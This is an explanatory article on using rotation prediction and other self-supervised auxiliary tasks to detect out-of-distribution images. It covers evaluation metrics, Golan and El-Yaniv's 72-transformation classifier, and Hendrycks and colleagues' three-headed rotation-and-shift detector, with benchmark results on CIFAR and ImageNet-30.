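# Rotation prediction and other self-supervised auxiliary tasks for anomaly detection

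## Detecting unfamiliar images, and learning from labels the data supply

Anomaly detection is the task of flagging inputs that differ from a model's training data. In work on images, such an input is usually called out-of-distribution (OOD). An example is a photograph of a house number given to a network trained only on images of animals and vehicles. Other papers use the terms "anomaly", "novelty" or "outlier". Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish anomaly detection, which strictly allows a few anomalies in the training set, from novelty detection, which assumes a clean one, but they note that most authors ignore this distinction.

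Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups found that a network gets better at detecting unfamiliar images if it is trained on an auxiliary task whose labels come from the images themselves. The best-known such task is rotation prediction. A program rotates each training image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network predicts the angle, so no human labelling is needed. It is not obvious why this helps, and how much it helps varies considerably between tests.

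### Confidence on images of no known class

An image classifier computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into positive probabilities that sum to one. No output stands for "none of these", so the classifier divides all the probability among the known classes even when an image is unfamiliar, and it rarely divides it evenly. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute the unevenness to the exponential in the softmax, which turns a slightly larger logit into a much larger probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence in the digit it chose was 91%.

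*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common kind of network can become arbitrarily confident far from its training data. The proof covers networks built on the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on each logit changes linearly with the factor, so the logit with the largest slope rises further and further above the rest, and the probability of its class tends to 100%. This holds for almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the weights.

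Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly cover real images, because pixel values have a fixed range, but they also measured confidence on real images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, averaged 95% confidence on new CIFAR-10 images and 80% on images of house numbers. A follow-up, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), proved that adding an extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data, but the proof does not address whether a network can recognise an ordinary photograph of the wrong object.

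### Scores, thresholds and two ways to grade them

A detector gives each input x an anomaly score S(x), higher for stranger inputs, and flags x when S(x) reaches a threshold. Some papers reverse the sign and call it a normality score. The simplest score for a classifier, proposed by Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the negative of the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the highest probability given to any class. It works better than the noise experiment suggests. Their CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 72% confidence on photographs of scenes, which is far too high as a probability of being right. But detection depends only on how the scores rank, and confidence on familiar images was usually higher still.

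The standard measure of that order is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar images score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three OOD images score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The OOD image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. Guessing gives 50%. Calculating the AUROC doesn't require a threshold, which is convenient for comparing methods, but anyone deploying a method still has to choose a threshold.

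FPR95 is the error rate on one group of images when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the other group, and lower is better. Researchers have never agreed on which group is which. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) sets the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD images and reports the share of familiar images that raise a false alarm. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey of detectors built on models that learn from images with captions, sets it to accept 95% of the familiar images and reports the share of OOD images that are also accepted. The convention has even changed within one benchmark. *OpenOOD* (2022) counted familiar images as the positive class, while its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), counts OOD images as positive.

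An FPR95 means little without its convention, because the two conventions can give very different values. Suppose 100 familiar images all score between 0.3 and 0.5, while 90 of 100 OOD images score 0.9 and the other ten score 0.2. Catching 95 of the OOD images requires lowering the threshold to 0.2, which flags every familiar image and gives an FPR95 of 100%. Accepting 95 of the familiar images allows a threshold near 0.5, which misses only the ten low-scoring OOD images and gives an FPR95 of 10%. The AUROC is 90% under either convention, because swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

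### Three settings, and how near is near

What the detector may see in training defines the setting.

- In **one-class detection** all training images belong to one class, and everything else is an anomaly.
- In **labelled multi-class detection** there are several classes with labels. A classifier trained on them must also flag inputs from none of them.
- In **unlabelled multi-class detection** the training set again holds several classes, but without their labels, and the OOD images come from other datasets. MSP is not an option here, because there is no classifier to take it from.

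Most one-class results follow a one-versus-rest protocol. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) gives the CIFAR-10 version. A model trains on the 5,000 training images of one class, say horses, and then scores all 10,000 test images. The 1,000 horses count as normal, and the 9,000 images from the other nine classes count as anomalies. The procedure is repeated for each class, and the ten AUROCs are averaged. Because the protocol reuses a classification dataset, the test images are already labelled. Having nine anomalies for every normal image is unrealistic, but AUROC does not depend on that ratio. The average also hides wide variation between classes, as the results below show.

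A handful of datasets recur throughout this literature:

| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels, ten classes of animals and vehicles | Training data |
| CIFAR-100 | Same format, 100 classes in 20 superclasses | Training data, or OOD images for CIFAR-10 |
| SVHN | House numbers, 32×32 pixels | OOD images for CIFAR-10 |
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Small greyscale images of digits and of fashion products | One-class tests; MNIST also as OOD images |
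| ImageNet-1K | About 1.2 million training photographs, 1,000 classes | Large-scale tests, often through a subset |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 ImageNet classes at 64×64 pixels | OOD images for CIFAR |
| LSUN, Places365 | Photographs of scenes | OOD images |
| Textures | Surfaces and patterns | OOD images |

OOD images also differ in how much they resemble the training data. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, describes near OOD as similar but unseen classes and far OOD as datasets with substantially different content. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near, after removing 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR's classes, and digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far. The distinction is less clear for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and they based it on how difficult each dataset was for existing detectors. This put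 iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, in the far group, whereas the survey of CLIP-like models lists it as near. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) point out in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that one-versus-rest tests on CIFAR-10 belong at the near end, because the anomalies come from the same dataset at the same resolution, and classes such as truck and car are not so different.

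### The detectors of 2018

MSP was the baseline when labels were available, but without them researchers mostly relied on reconstruction. An autoencoder compresses an image through a narrow layer and then tries to rebuild it. Researchers train it only on normal images, hoping it will rebuild those well and others badly, so that the reconstruction error can serve as the anomaly score. If the narrow layer is too wide, the network copies whatever comes in, and if it is too narrow, the network returns something close to the average image. Pixel error is also a crude measure. Salehi and colleagues note that a perfect reconstruction shifted by one pixel still gets a high error.

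The older one-class support vector machine (SVM) maps the training points into a feature space through a kernel, a function that measures similarity between pairs of points, and finds the plane that best separates most of them from the origin. It classifies points on the origin's side as anomalies. A related method, support vector data description (SVDD), instead finds the smallest sphere that encloses most of the data.

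Ruff and colleagues put a neural network in place of the fixed kernel and called the result Deep SVDD. The network φ maps each image to a point, and training pulls the points of all n normal images towards a fixed centre c:

$$\min_{W}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2 \;+\; \text{a penalty on large weights } W$$

The anomaly score of a new image is its squared distance from c. The network could minimize this distance during training by mapping every input to c, normal or not. To prevent this collapse, Ruff and colleagues fix c in advance, remove the network's bias terms (the constants added in each layer) and avoid activation functions that level off at a non-zero value. Salehi and colleagues report that the collapse can still happen when training runs for very long.

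These methods worked quite well on handwritten digits but not very well on CIFAR-10, where Deep SVDD's AUROC ranged from 51% with birds as the normal class, barely above chance, to 76% with ships. Averaged over the ten classes, the results of Ruff and colleagues are 64.8% for Deep SVDD, 64.8% for the one-class SVM, 64.9% for kernel density estimation (a classical method that scores a point by how many training points lie close to it) and 59.4% for the autoencoder. The SVM had an advantage because a small sample of test images guided one of its settings, but kernel density estimation had no such help. Deep SVDD therefore had no lead over its classical rivals on these photographs, and this was the level that transformation prediction had to beat.

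Outlier exposure, an approach from the same year that later papers use as a yardstick, trains the detector on a large auxiliary set of real outliers. For a classifier, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich added a second term to the usual loss, which rewards the network for spreading its probability evenly over the classes when the input is an outlier. Their outliers for CIFAR-10 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after they removed any images that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. Across a range of OOD test sets not used in training, the average AUROC of MSP rose from 89.3% to 97.8%, and the rate of false alarms on familiar images, measured when 95% of OOD images are caught, fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. When they used noise-distorted images as outliers instead, the classifier memorised the look of the noise and detected new OOD images no better than before. Outlier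 exposure therefore needs a large, varied set of real outliers, which self-supervised methods try to do without.

### Learning features by predicting rotations

Self-supervised learning began with a different aim. Labelling images by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers looked for tasks with automatic labels that would still force a network to learn useful features, the internal measurements from which it computes its answers. Earlier tasks included colouring greyscale photographs and working out the relative position of two patches. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, proposed the four-way rotation task. Write $g(X|y)$ for image X under rotation y, and $F^y$ for the probability that the network assigns to rotation y. The loss for one image is

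$$\text{loss}(X) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{y=1}^{4}\log F^{y}\big(g(X|y)\big)$$

This is ordinary classification with four classes. The network processes all four copies of an image in the same batch, and the loss is high when the network gives the true rotation a low probability.

The only evidence that a photograph has been rotated is that something in it is the wrong way up. To predict the rotation, a network therefore has to learn how objects normally stand, for example that a dog's legs point down or that eyes sit above a mouth. People tend to photograph objects upright, which gives the task a definite answer. A picture of a ball has no such answer, and Gidaris and colleagues list round objects as the exception. They chose right angles because a program can produce these rotations by flipping and transposing the grid of pixels, which leaves no trace of the operation. Other transformations,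 such as rescaling, require resampling, and a network can learn to detect the resampling and ignore the object.

Experiments by Gidaris and colleagues show that features learned by predicting rotations carry a lot of information about objects. They trained a network on rotations using CIFAR-10 without its labels, froze the first two of its blocks of layers, and trained only a third block, with labels, to name the objects. Accuracy reached 91.16%, compared with 92.80% for the same architecture trained with labels throughout and 72.50% when the two frozen blocks had random weights. Their claim that the rotation task is "essentially impossible" without first learning to recognise objects and their parts is too strong. A network could work out the rotation of many photographs from the positions of the sky and road, without being able to recognise a truck.

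In those experiments, four rotations gave better features than two or eight, so more transformations are not automatically better. The features also became less useful towards the output. In a four-block network, a classifier on top of the second block scored 89.06%, while one on top of the fourth scored only 61.73%. Gidaris and colleagues suppose that the last layers specialise in predicting rotation. In the same year, Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) turned this kind of task into an anomaly detector in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, using 72 transformations instead of four.

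### The contrastive loss

By 2020 another kind of self-supervised task had overtaken rotation prediction as a way to learn features. Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to give the two copies similar features, and copies of different images dissimilar ones. The version that the detection papers build on is SimCLR, from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. From a batch of N images it makes 2N copies by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The network turns copy i into a list of numbers $z_i$, and sim is the cosine similarity of two such lists: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. If copies i and j come from the same image, the loss for that pair is

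$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

The task is to pick copy i's partner out of the other 2N − 1 copies. The fraction is the probability of a correct pick, computed with a softmax as in a classifier. For example, two images give four copies. Suppose copy i has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of the other two. If the temperature τ is 0.5, the probability of a correct pick is 71% and the loss is 0.34. If τ is 0.1, the probability is more than 99.9% and the loss is near zero. A low temperature thus exaggerates small differences in similarity.

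The choice of alterations determines which shortcuts the network can use. Chen and colleagues observed that two crops of one photograph tend to share the same colours, so a network trained with cropping alone can match them by colour without learning any shapes. Distorting the colours removes that shortcut. They also tried rotation but left it out of their standard recipe. Including it would have trained the network to produce similar features for an upright dog and an upside-down dog, discarding the information that rotation prediction depends on. The loss can instead treat the upside-down dog as a different image and push its features away from those of the upright one.

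## Classifying 72 geometric transformations of one class

The first anomaly detector based on transformation prediction, by Golan and El-Yaniv, is older and simpler than the contrastive methods. They designed it for one-class detection, where all the training images belong to one class and an ordinary classifier has nothing to tell apart. They therefore used geometric transformations to make 72 versions of each image and trained a network to identify which transformation had been applied. They expected a network trained on horses, for example, to identify the transformations less reliably in pictures of anything else, and they used that drop in reliability as the sign of an anomaly.

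### Building the classifier

Each transformation flips the image left to right or leaves it alone (two options), shifts it sideways by a quarter of its width in either direction or not at all (three), shifts it vertically in the same way (three), and rotates it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees (four). That makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 72 combinations. One of them changes nothing, so the unaltered image is one of the 72 classes. When a shift leaves an empty strip at the edge, a mirror image of the part next to it fills the gap.

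The procedure has four steps:

1. Apply all 72 transformations to every training image, and label each copy with the number of its transformation. For CIFAR-10, 5,000 horses become 360,000 labelled images.
2. Train a classifier with 72 outputs to predict that label, using the standard classification loss.
3. Run the transformed training images through the finished classifier again, and record how its outputs are usually distributed for each transformation. The simpler of the two scores below skips this step.
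4. To test a new image, apply all 72 transformations to it, run every copy through the classifier, and combine the 72 outputs into one normality score. A low score indicates an anomaly.

Golan and El-Yaniv trained a Wide ResNet, a common type of image classifier, for three passes over the enlarged dataset. This gives about as many updates as 200 passes over the original images, the training length they used for most of the rival methods. Testing is the computationally demanding part, since the network must run 72 times for each new image.

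Salehi and colleagues point out that this design avoids the collapse that can occur in Deep SVDD. A network that maps every input to the same point cannot distinguish the 72 transformations, so its loss would stay high. But the method depends on the choice of transformations. Salehi and colleagues note that the transformed versions should overlap as little as possible, because the classifier cannot separate two transformations that produce the same image.

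### Two ways to combine the outputs

Write $T_0,\dots,T_{k-1}$ for the transformations and $y(T_j(x))$ for the list of k probabilities that the classifier computes for copy j of image x. The simpler score is the average probability of the correct answer:

$$\hat{n}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\big[y(T_j(x))\big]_j$$

Suppose the only transformations are the four rotations and the normal class is horses. For a new photograph of a horse, the classifier might give the true rotation a probability of 0.95, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.91 on the four rotated copies, for an average score of 0.92. For a photograph of a frog, the probabilities might be 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, for a score of 0.40. Any threshold between 0.40 and 0.92 separates the two images. A classifier that gave all four rotations equal probability would score 0.25.

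This score ignores how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong answers. It also treats every hesitation as a sign of an anomaly, even where normal images regularly cause the same hesitation. The score that Golan and El-Yaniv used for their main results corrects both faults with the Dirichlet distribution, a standard probability distribution over lists of positive numbers that sum to one. For each transformation i they fit a Dirichlet distribution to the classifier's outputs on the training images, which gives k parameters $\alpha_{i0},\dots,\alpha_{i,k-1}$. The normality score is the log-likelihood of the new image's outputs under these distributions, without the terms that are the same for every image:

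$$n(x)=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}(\alpha_{ij}-1)\,\log\big[y(T_i(x))\big]_j$$

If $\alpha_{ij}$ is above 1, the score falls as the classifier's probability for answer $j$ approaches zero. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is below 1, which happens when normal images almost never receive that answer, the score falls as the probability rises.

The Dirichlet score can rank images differently from the simple average. Suppose there are only two transformations and normal images look the same under both, so the classifier usually divides its probability about evenly and the fitted parameters are 5 and 5. An image with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 contributes 4 log 0.5 + 4 log 0.5, or about −5.5, to the score, while an image with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05 contributes about −12.2. The Dirichlet score rates the second image as less normal because the classifier is rarely that confident on normal images. The simple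 average would rate it as more normal if the confident answer was correct.

Adding the log-likelihoods treats the 72 outputs as independent. Golan and El-Yaniv acknowledge that this is usually false, as all 72 come from the same picture. They also fit the Dirichlet parameters to the classifier's training images, where its answers are likely to be unusually good, and suggest that a separate set of images might work better. They report that the simple average gave only slightly worse results than the Dirichlet score. GOAD, a 2020 revision of the method, dropped the Dirichlet fit and scored each transformed copy by its distance from a centre for that transformation.

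### Results on one-class tests

Golan and El-Yaniv ran the one-versus-rest protocol on CIFAR-10, the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST. They also tested their method on larger photographs of cats and dogs. The table compares its AUROC, averaged over the normal classes, with that of the rival method with the highest average.

| Test | Transformation classifier | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
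| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 86.0% | 64.8% (Deep SVDD) |
| CIFAR-100, 20 superclasses | 78.7% | 63.1% (one-class SVM on autoencoder features) |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 classes | 93.5% | 92.8% (one-class SVM on pixels) |
| Cats versus dogs, 2 classes | 88.8% | 52.5% (one-class SVM on autoencoder features) |

Golan and El-Yaniv chose the SVMs' settings in hindsight, picking whichever gave the highest test AUROC, an advantage their own method did not have. The Deep SVDD figure comes from Ruff and colleagues' paper. Deep SVDD used a different network, restricted to prevent collapse, so some of the 21-point gap may come from the network rather than the training task. A larger Wide ResNet further improved Golan and El-Yaniv's own CIFAR-10 results.

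The reported 32% improvement on CIFAR-10 is relative, since the gain of 21.2 percentage points is about a third of Deep SVDD's AUROC of 64.8%. The 67% improvement reported for cats and dogs is also relative and corresponds to a gain of about 36 points. Ratios of this kind are hard to interpret because random guessing already gives an AUROC of 50%. A more informative measure is how often a detector wrongly ranks a pair of one normal and one anomalous image. Deep SVDD ranked the normal image as more anomalous in about 35% of pairs, and the transformation classifier did so in 14%.

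The classifier's lead over other methods was largest on the cats-and-dogs test, which used 64×64-pixel images and 10,000 training images per class. Its AUROC was 88.3% with cats as the normal class and 89.2% with dogs, while every other method averaged between 47% and 53%, which is no better than guessing. These scores suggest that the network relied on details particular to the animal in its training set. Cats and dogs stand the same way up, so a network that had learned only that legs point down would identify rotations equally well in both.

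On CIFAR-10 the new method's AUROC ranged from 72.4% for cats to 95.7% for cars, with horses at 95.5%. Cars and horses were among the classes on which the older methods did worst; the best of those methods reached 65.9% on cars and 67.3% on horses. An older method scored higher only on aeroplanes, where an SVM on autoencoder features reached 74.9% and the new method 74.7%. This may be partly because a plane against an empty sky gives fewer clues to its orientation than a car on a road.

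AUROC also overstates how usable the results are. In a one-versus-rest test on CIFAR-100, only 5% of the test images are normal. Golan and El-Yaniv therefore also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which here is roughly the share of normal images among those the detector accepts, averaged over thresholds. Guessing would give about 5%. Their method reached 29.1% and the best competing method 14.8%, so on this average most of the accepted images were still anomalies. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 52.7% and 27.6%. On Fashion-MNIST, the SVM on autoencoder features scored 69.8% and the transformation classifier 67.3%, so it is hard to claim any real advance on that dataset.

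These were large gains for 2018, but the CIFAR-10 test has since become easy for detectors that start from a network pretrained on a large image collection. *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks* (2025) reports 99.3%.

### Which classes it handles badly

The CIFAR-100 average combines very different results. The AUROC was 93.8% for trees and 92.1% for people, but only 65.0% for insects, 59.1% for household electrical devices and 58.0% for invertebrates other than insects. On these invertebrates, both versions of the SVM did better, at about 65%. Golan and El-Yaniv attribute the weak results to diversity within the normal class.

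Diversity is probably not the whole explanation. The results also fit a simpler rule, that the method works when the normal images share an orientation. Every superclass combines five kinds of object, and some of the most varied gave good results. The first of the two vehicle superclasses, which includes bicycles, buses and trains, had an AUROC of 90.7%. These vehicles all stand on the ground with their wheels down. Crabs, spiders and worms have no such fixed position in a photograph, especially one taken from above, and neither do telephones or keyboards. Golan and El-Yaniv did not run an experiment that separates the two explanations.

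### Digits that look the same in a mirror

They did test a related idea directly on the handwritten digits of MNIST. In each of three experiments, they trained a classifier on one digit using only two transformations, then measured how well it separated that digit from another digit.

In the first experiment, the normal digit was 8, the anomaly was 3, and the classifier had to tell whether the image had been flipped left to right. The AUROC was 64.6%. An 8 looks much the same when flipped, so the classifier can learn to do little better than give each answer a probability of about half. Training on 8s also doesn't teach it to use the open side of a digit, so its outputs for a 3 are much like those for an 8.

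Swapping the two digits, so that 3 was the normal class and 8 the anomaly, raised the AUROC to 95.7%. A 3 opens to the left and its mirror image opens to the right, so a classifier trained on 3s learns to tell them apart with confidence. An 8 has no open side, so the classifier is less confident and the score is lower.

In the last experiment, Golan and El-Yaniv again used 8 as the normal digit but replaced the flip with a shift of 7 pixels, a quarter of the image's width. A shifted 8 is easy to distinguish from an unshifted one, and the AUROC was 91.9%.

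Golan and El-Yaniv conclude that the classifier must be able to predict the transformations of normal images, and that those of anomalies should be hard for it to predict. Developers can check the first condition with normal images alone, but the second depends on anomalies that nobody has seen yet. If an anomaly shares with normal images the feature that reveals the transformation, it will get a high normality score however much it differs in other ways.

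The full method does not share the two-transformation experiment's failure on 8. *Attribute Restoration Framework for Anomaly Detection* (2019), which proposes a competing detector, lists results for the transformation classifier on all ten MNIST digits, each in turn as the normal class against the other nine. The average AUROC was 98.0%, with 97.2% for 8. A larger set of transformations makes symmetry less of a problem, because a class that looks the same after one of them will usually look different after another. The lowest AUROC was 91.6%, for 1, the simplest shape in the dataset, on which a plain autoencoder reached 99.3%.

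Symmetry may also explain part of the narrow margin on Fashion-MNIST. The SVM on pixels beat the transformation classifier on three of the ten classes (dresses, shirts and T-shirts), all garments whose left and right halves nearly match. But coats, pullovers and trousers are just as symmetrical, and the transformation classifier beat the SVM on those.

Golan and El-Yaniv also tested what gives an image a high score. They trained a classifier on 3s with a few geometric transformations, took an image of a 0, and changed its pixels in 200 small steps, each in the direction that raised the simple normality score. The 0 became deformed and began to resemble a 3. Images of 3s hardly changed under the same procedure. This is good evidence that, at least for digits, the score responds to the shape of the normal class. However, they show only a couple of examples of each kind, and an untextured digit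 on a black background has far fewer misleading cues than a photograph.

### Using the transformation task beside class labels

Golan and El-Yaniv worked mostly with one class at a time, but they also tried the labelled multi-class setting. They gave one Wide ResNet two output layers, one to predict the category (cat, truck and so on) and one to predict the transformation, and trained both on CIFAR-10. At test time they ignored the category output and calculated the simple normality score from the transformation output. The labels could therefore help only by shaping the features that the two output layers share.

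They compared this two-headed classifier with ODIN, a detector proposed in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017). ODIN uses an ordinary trained classifier but changes how MSP is computed. It first adjusts every pixel of the input slightly in the direction that raises the highest class probability, then divides the logits by a large temperature before the softmax. The pixel adjustment tends to raise confidence more on familiar images than on OOD ones, which widens the gap between them. With Tiny ImageNet, shrunk to 32×32 pixels, as the OOD dataset, AUROC was 92.1% for ODIN and 95.7% for the two-headed classifier.

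This comparison depends heavily on the choice of network. Liang and colleagues obtained the 92.1% with a Wide ResNet, which is the natural match. With a DenseNet, another standard architecture, ODIN reached 98.5% on the same pair of datasets, well above the two-headed classifier. Changing the network made more difference than changing the method, since even plain MSP scored 94.1% on the DenseNet, against 91.0% on the Wide ResNet. However, Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's temperature and pixel adjustment on 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset, so the tuning used examples of what ODIN was supposed to detect. The two-headed classifier needed no such examples, and transformation prediction, unlike ODIN, also works without class labels.

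The result showed that the two tasks could share a network, but a single pair of datasets is too little evidence that the transformation task improves a labelled classifier in general.

### Choosing the transformations

Golan and El-Yaniv chose flips, shifts and rotations partly by trial and error. Early on they also included blurring, sharpening and gamma correction, which changes the brightness of the mid-tones, but they dropped these because they made detection worse. They did not publish the numbers. They suspect that these operations destroy features of the image that the network needs.

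Another possible reason, which Gidaris and colleagues had raised when they chose right-angle rotations, is that a network can recognise some transformations without knowing anything about the object. It can recognise blur from the soft edges in any small patch, whatever the picture shows. A classifier trained on horses could then recognise blur in a frog picture just as easily, and the task would not separate horses from frogs. Shifts may have the same problem, because the mirrored strip at the edge may reveal them.

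The published experiments do not settle how much each kind of transformation contributes. Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Golan and El-Yaniv's paper raised this point. One complained that the paper did not test how accuracy depends on the diversity of the transformations, and the other asked how much each one mattered and whether fewer would be enough. The first also wanted tests closer to real use, such as surveillance video with marked anomalies.

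*Attribute Restoration Framework for Anomaly Detection* compares the full set of 72 transformations with a classifier that predicts only rotations. On CIFAR-10, rotation alone reached 83.3%, and the other transformations together added less than three points. On ImageNet, with its thousand classes merged into ten groups of similar categories, rotation alone scored 76.2% and the full set only 70.1%. In one group, the full set scored 23 points lower than rotation alone. The extra transformations therefore helped little on small photographs and did harm on larger, more varied ones, although the comparison does not show which of them was responsible. When Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues built their own one-class detector in 2019, they kept the rotations and shifts and left out the flips.

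If the method's performance comes mostly from rotation, it depends on photographers usually keeping objects upright. Hermary, Gaudillière and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Geometric Bias in One-Class Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Feature Perturbation*, call this a geometric bias in the benchmarks. Images of spacecraft in orbit have no upright position, so a rotated satellite looks like any other satellite. Hermary and colleagues predict that rotation-based detectors would fail on such images. This is an inference, since they did not run those detectors on their spacecraft images, but the experiment with the digit 8 supports it. Their detector avoids rotation and uses features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. It averaged 84.5% on CIFAR-10, slightly below what Golan and El-Yaniv achieved in 2018 without pretraining, so orientation is evidently very informative on that benchmark.

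## Rotation prediction for one-class detectors and labelled classifiers

A year after the 72-transformation classifier, Hendrycks and colleagues rebuilt the method with fewer transformations and a different output layer, and the new detector did clearly better on one-class tests. They also added rotation prediction to an ordinary classifier of ten labelled classes. This classifier improved too, but mostly on images that looked nothing like its training data.

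### Three output layers for 36 transformations

The older method uses a single softmax to predict the whole combination of flip, shift and rotation. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the flips and gave the network three separate output layers, or heads, which share the same features. One head predicts the rotation (four options), one the vertical shift (8 pixels up, 8 pixels down or none) and one the horizontal shift (also three options). Together, the heads cover 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations with only ten outputs.

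To score a new image, the detector makes all 36 copies of it. Write $x_{rst}$ for the copy with rotation r, vertical shift s and horizontal shift t. The score adds up the probabilities that the heads give to the correct answers:

$$\sum_{r}\sum_{s}\sum_{t}\Big[p_{\text{rot}}(r\,|\,x_{rst})+p_{\text{vert}}(s\,|\,x_{rst})+p_{\text{horiz}}(t\,|\,x_{rst})\Big]$$

A perfect network would score 108, three for each copy, and a network that gave every option equal probability would score 33. The paper calls this sum an anomaly score, but familiar images get high scores, so a detector has to reverse the sum's sign.

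Dropping the flips makes sense for most photographs. A horse can face left or right, so its mirror image looks as ordinary as the original, and a network has little chance of detecting the flip. Hendrycks and colleagues instead used mirrored copies as extra training images, but did not train the network to identify them as flipped.

They ran the one-versus-rest protocol on CIFAR-10 and compared the three-headed network with several others. One has the same architecture and training settings but predicts only the rotation. Another is a supervised detector, which learns to separate the normal class from the real outliers used in outlier exposure. "Supervised" is slightly misleading, because those outliers include none of the CIFAR images used as anomalies in the test. The table gives AUROCs for four of the ten classes and the mean over all ten.

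| Normal class | 72 transformations, as listed by Hendrycks and colleagues | Rotation only | Three heads | Supervised, with outliers | Three heads, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs | 82.0% | 81.6% | 90.9% | 93.3% | 97.1% |
| Horses | 88.7% | 93.7% | 96.5% | 87.9% | 98.8% |
| Ships | 89.5% | 90.7% | 95.2% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| Trucks | 83.4% | 88.8% | 93.3% | 92.1% | 98.5% |
| Mean of ten | 82.3% | 83.3% | 90.1% | 87.3% | 95.6% |

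Predicting the shifts as well as the rotation improved results by 6.8 points on average. Of the four classes shown, frogs gained most. Photographers often photograph frogs from above, which gives a rotation head few cues for predicting rotation, but shifts are still detectable because they move the frog off-centre.

The three-headed network also beat the supervised detector on average, though not on frogs. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize this result, but the last column seems more useful in practice because it shows that the two approaches work well together. To combine them, the researchers trained the heads to give every option equal probability for outliers. They rotated and shifted the outliers like the normal images, so that the network could not tell them apart by the transformations alone. The share of pairs in which the detector ranks a normal image as more anomalous than a real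 anomaly fell from 9.9% to 4.4%, so a good collection of outliers is probably still worth using.

Self-supervision in general does not explain these gains. Deep InfoMax, which trains features to preserve as much information about the image as possible, averaged 57.9%, slightly below the one-class SVM's 58.8%. Invariant Information Clustering, which groups images without labels, reached 67.4%. It trains features to stay the same when the image is rotated, scaled or skewed, which is nearly the opposite of predicting the rotation.

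### Why the older method appears at 82.3%

Golan and El-Yaniv report a mean of 86.0% on the same test, rather than 82.3%. Their figures are also higher for all four classes in the table: 83.4% for frogs, 95.5% for horses, 93.3% for ships and 91.3% for trucks.

The lower figures most likely come from an early draft. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the preprint, whose first version scored images by averaging the probabilities assigned to the correct transformations, without the Dirichlet distribution that Golan and El-Yaniv added later. Other results in that version were lower too. With dogs as the normal class in the cats-and-dogs test, the AUROC was 87.1%, compared with 89.2% in the final paper.

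The full set of 72 transformations seems slightly worse than rotation alone if its score is 82.3%, but 2.7 points better if its score is 86.0%. The higher figure also reduces the three-headed network's lead over the older method from 7.8 points to 4.1, and on horses the lead is only one point. Some of the remaining lead may come from the network, since Hendrycks and colleagues used a 16-layer Wide ResNet and Golan and El-Yaniv used a 10-layer one, and Golan and El-Yaniv found that a larger network improved their results. Neither group compared a single 36-way output with three heads on the same network, so it is unclear whether splitting the outputs helped.

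### Thirty classes from ImageNet

Hendrycks and colleagues then moved to larger photographs, cropped to 224×224 pixels. They chose 30 ImageNet classes with no obvious overlap, such as acorns, airliners and volcanoes, and trained a separate model on the 1,300 training images of each class. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so they collected another 50 for each to use in testing. They put the images online, and later papers reuse the set under the name ImageNet-30.

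Each model had to separate its own class from the other 29. The AUROCs below are averages over the 30 models.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Supervised, with outliers | 56.1% |
| Rotation | 65.3% |
| Rotation and shifts | 77.9% |
| Rotation, with self-attention | 81.6% |
| Rotation and shifts, with self-attention | 84.8% |
| Rotation, shifts and resizing, with self-attention | 85.7% |

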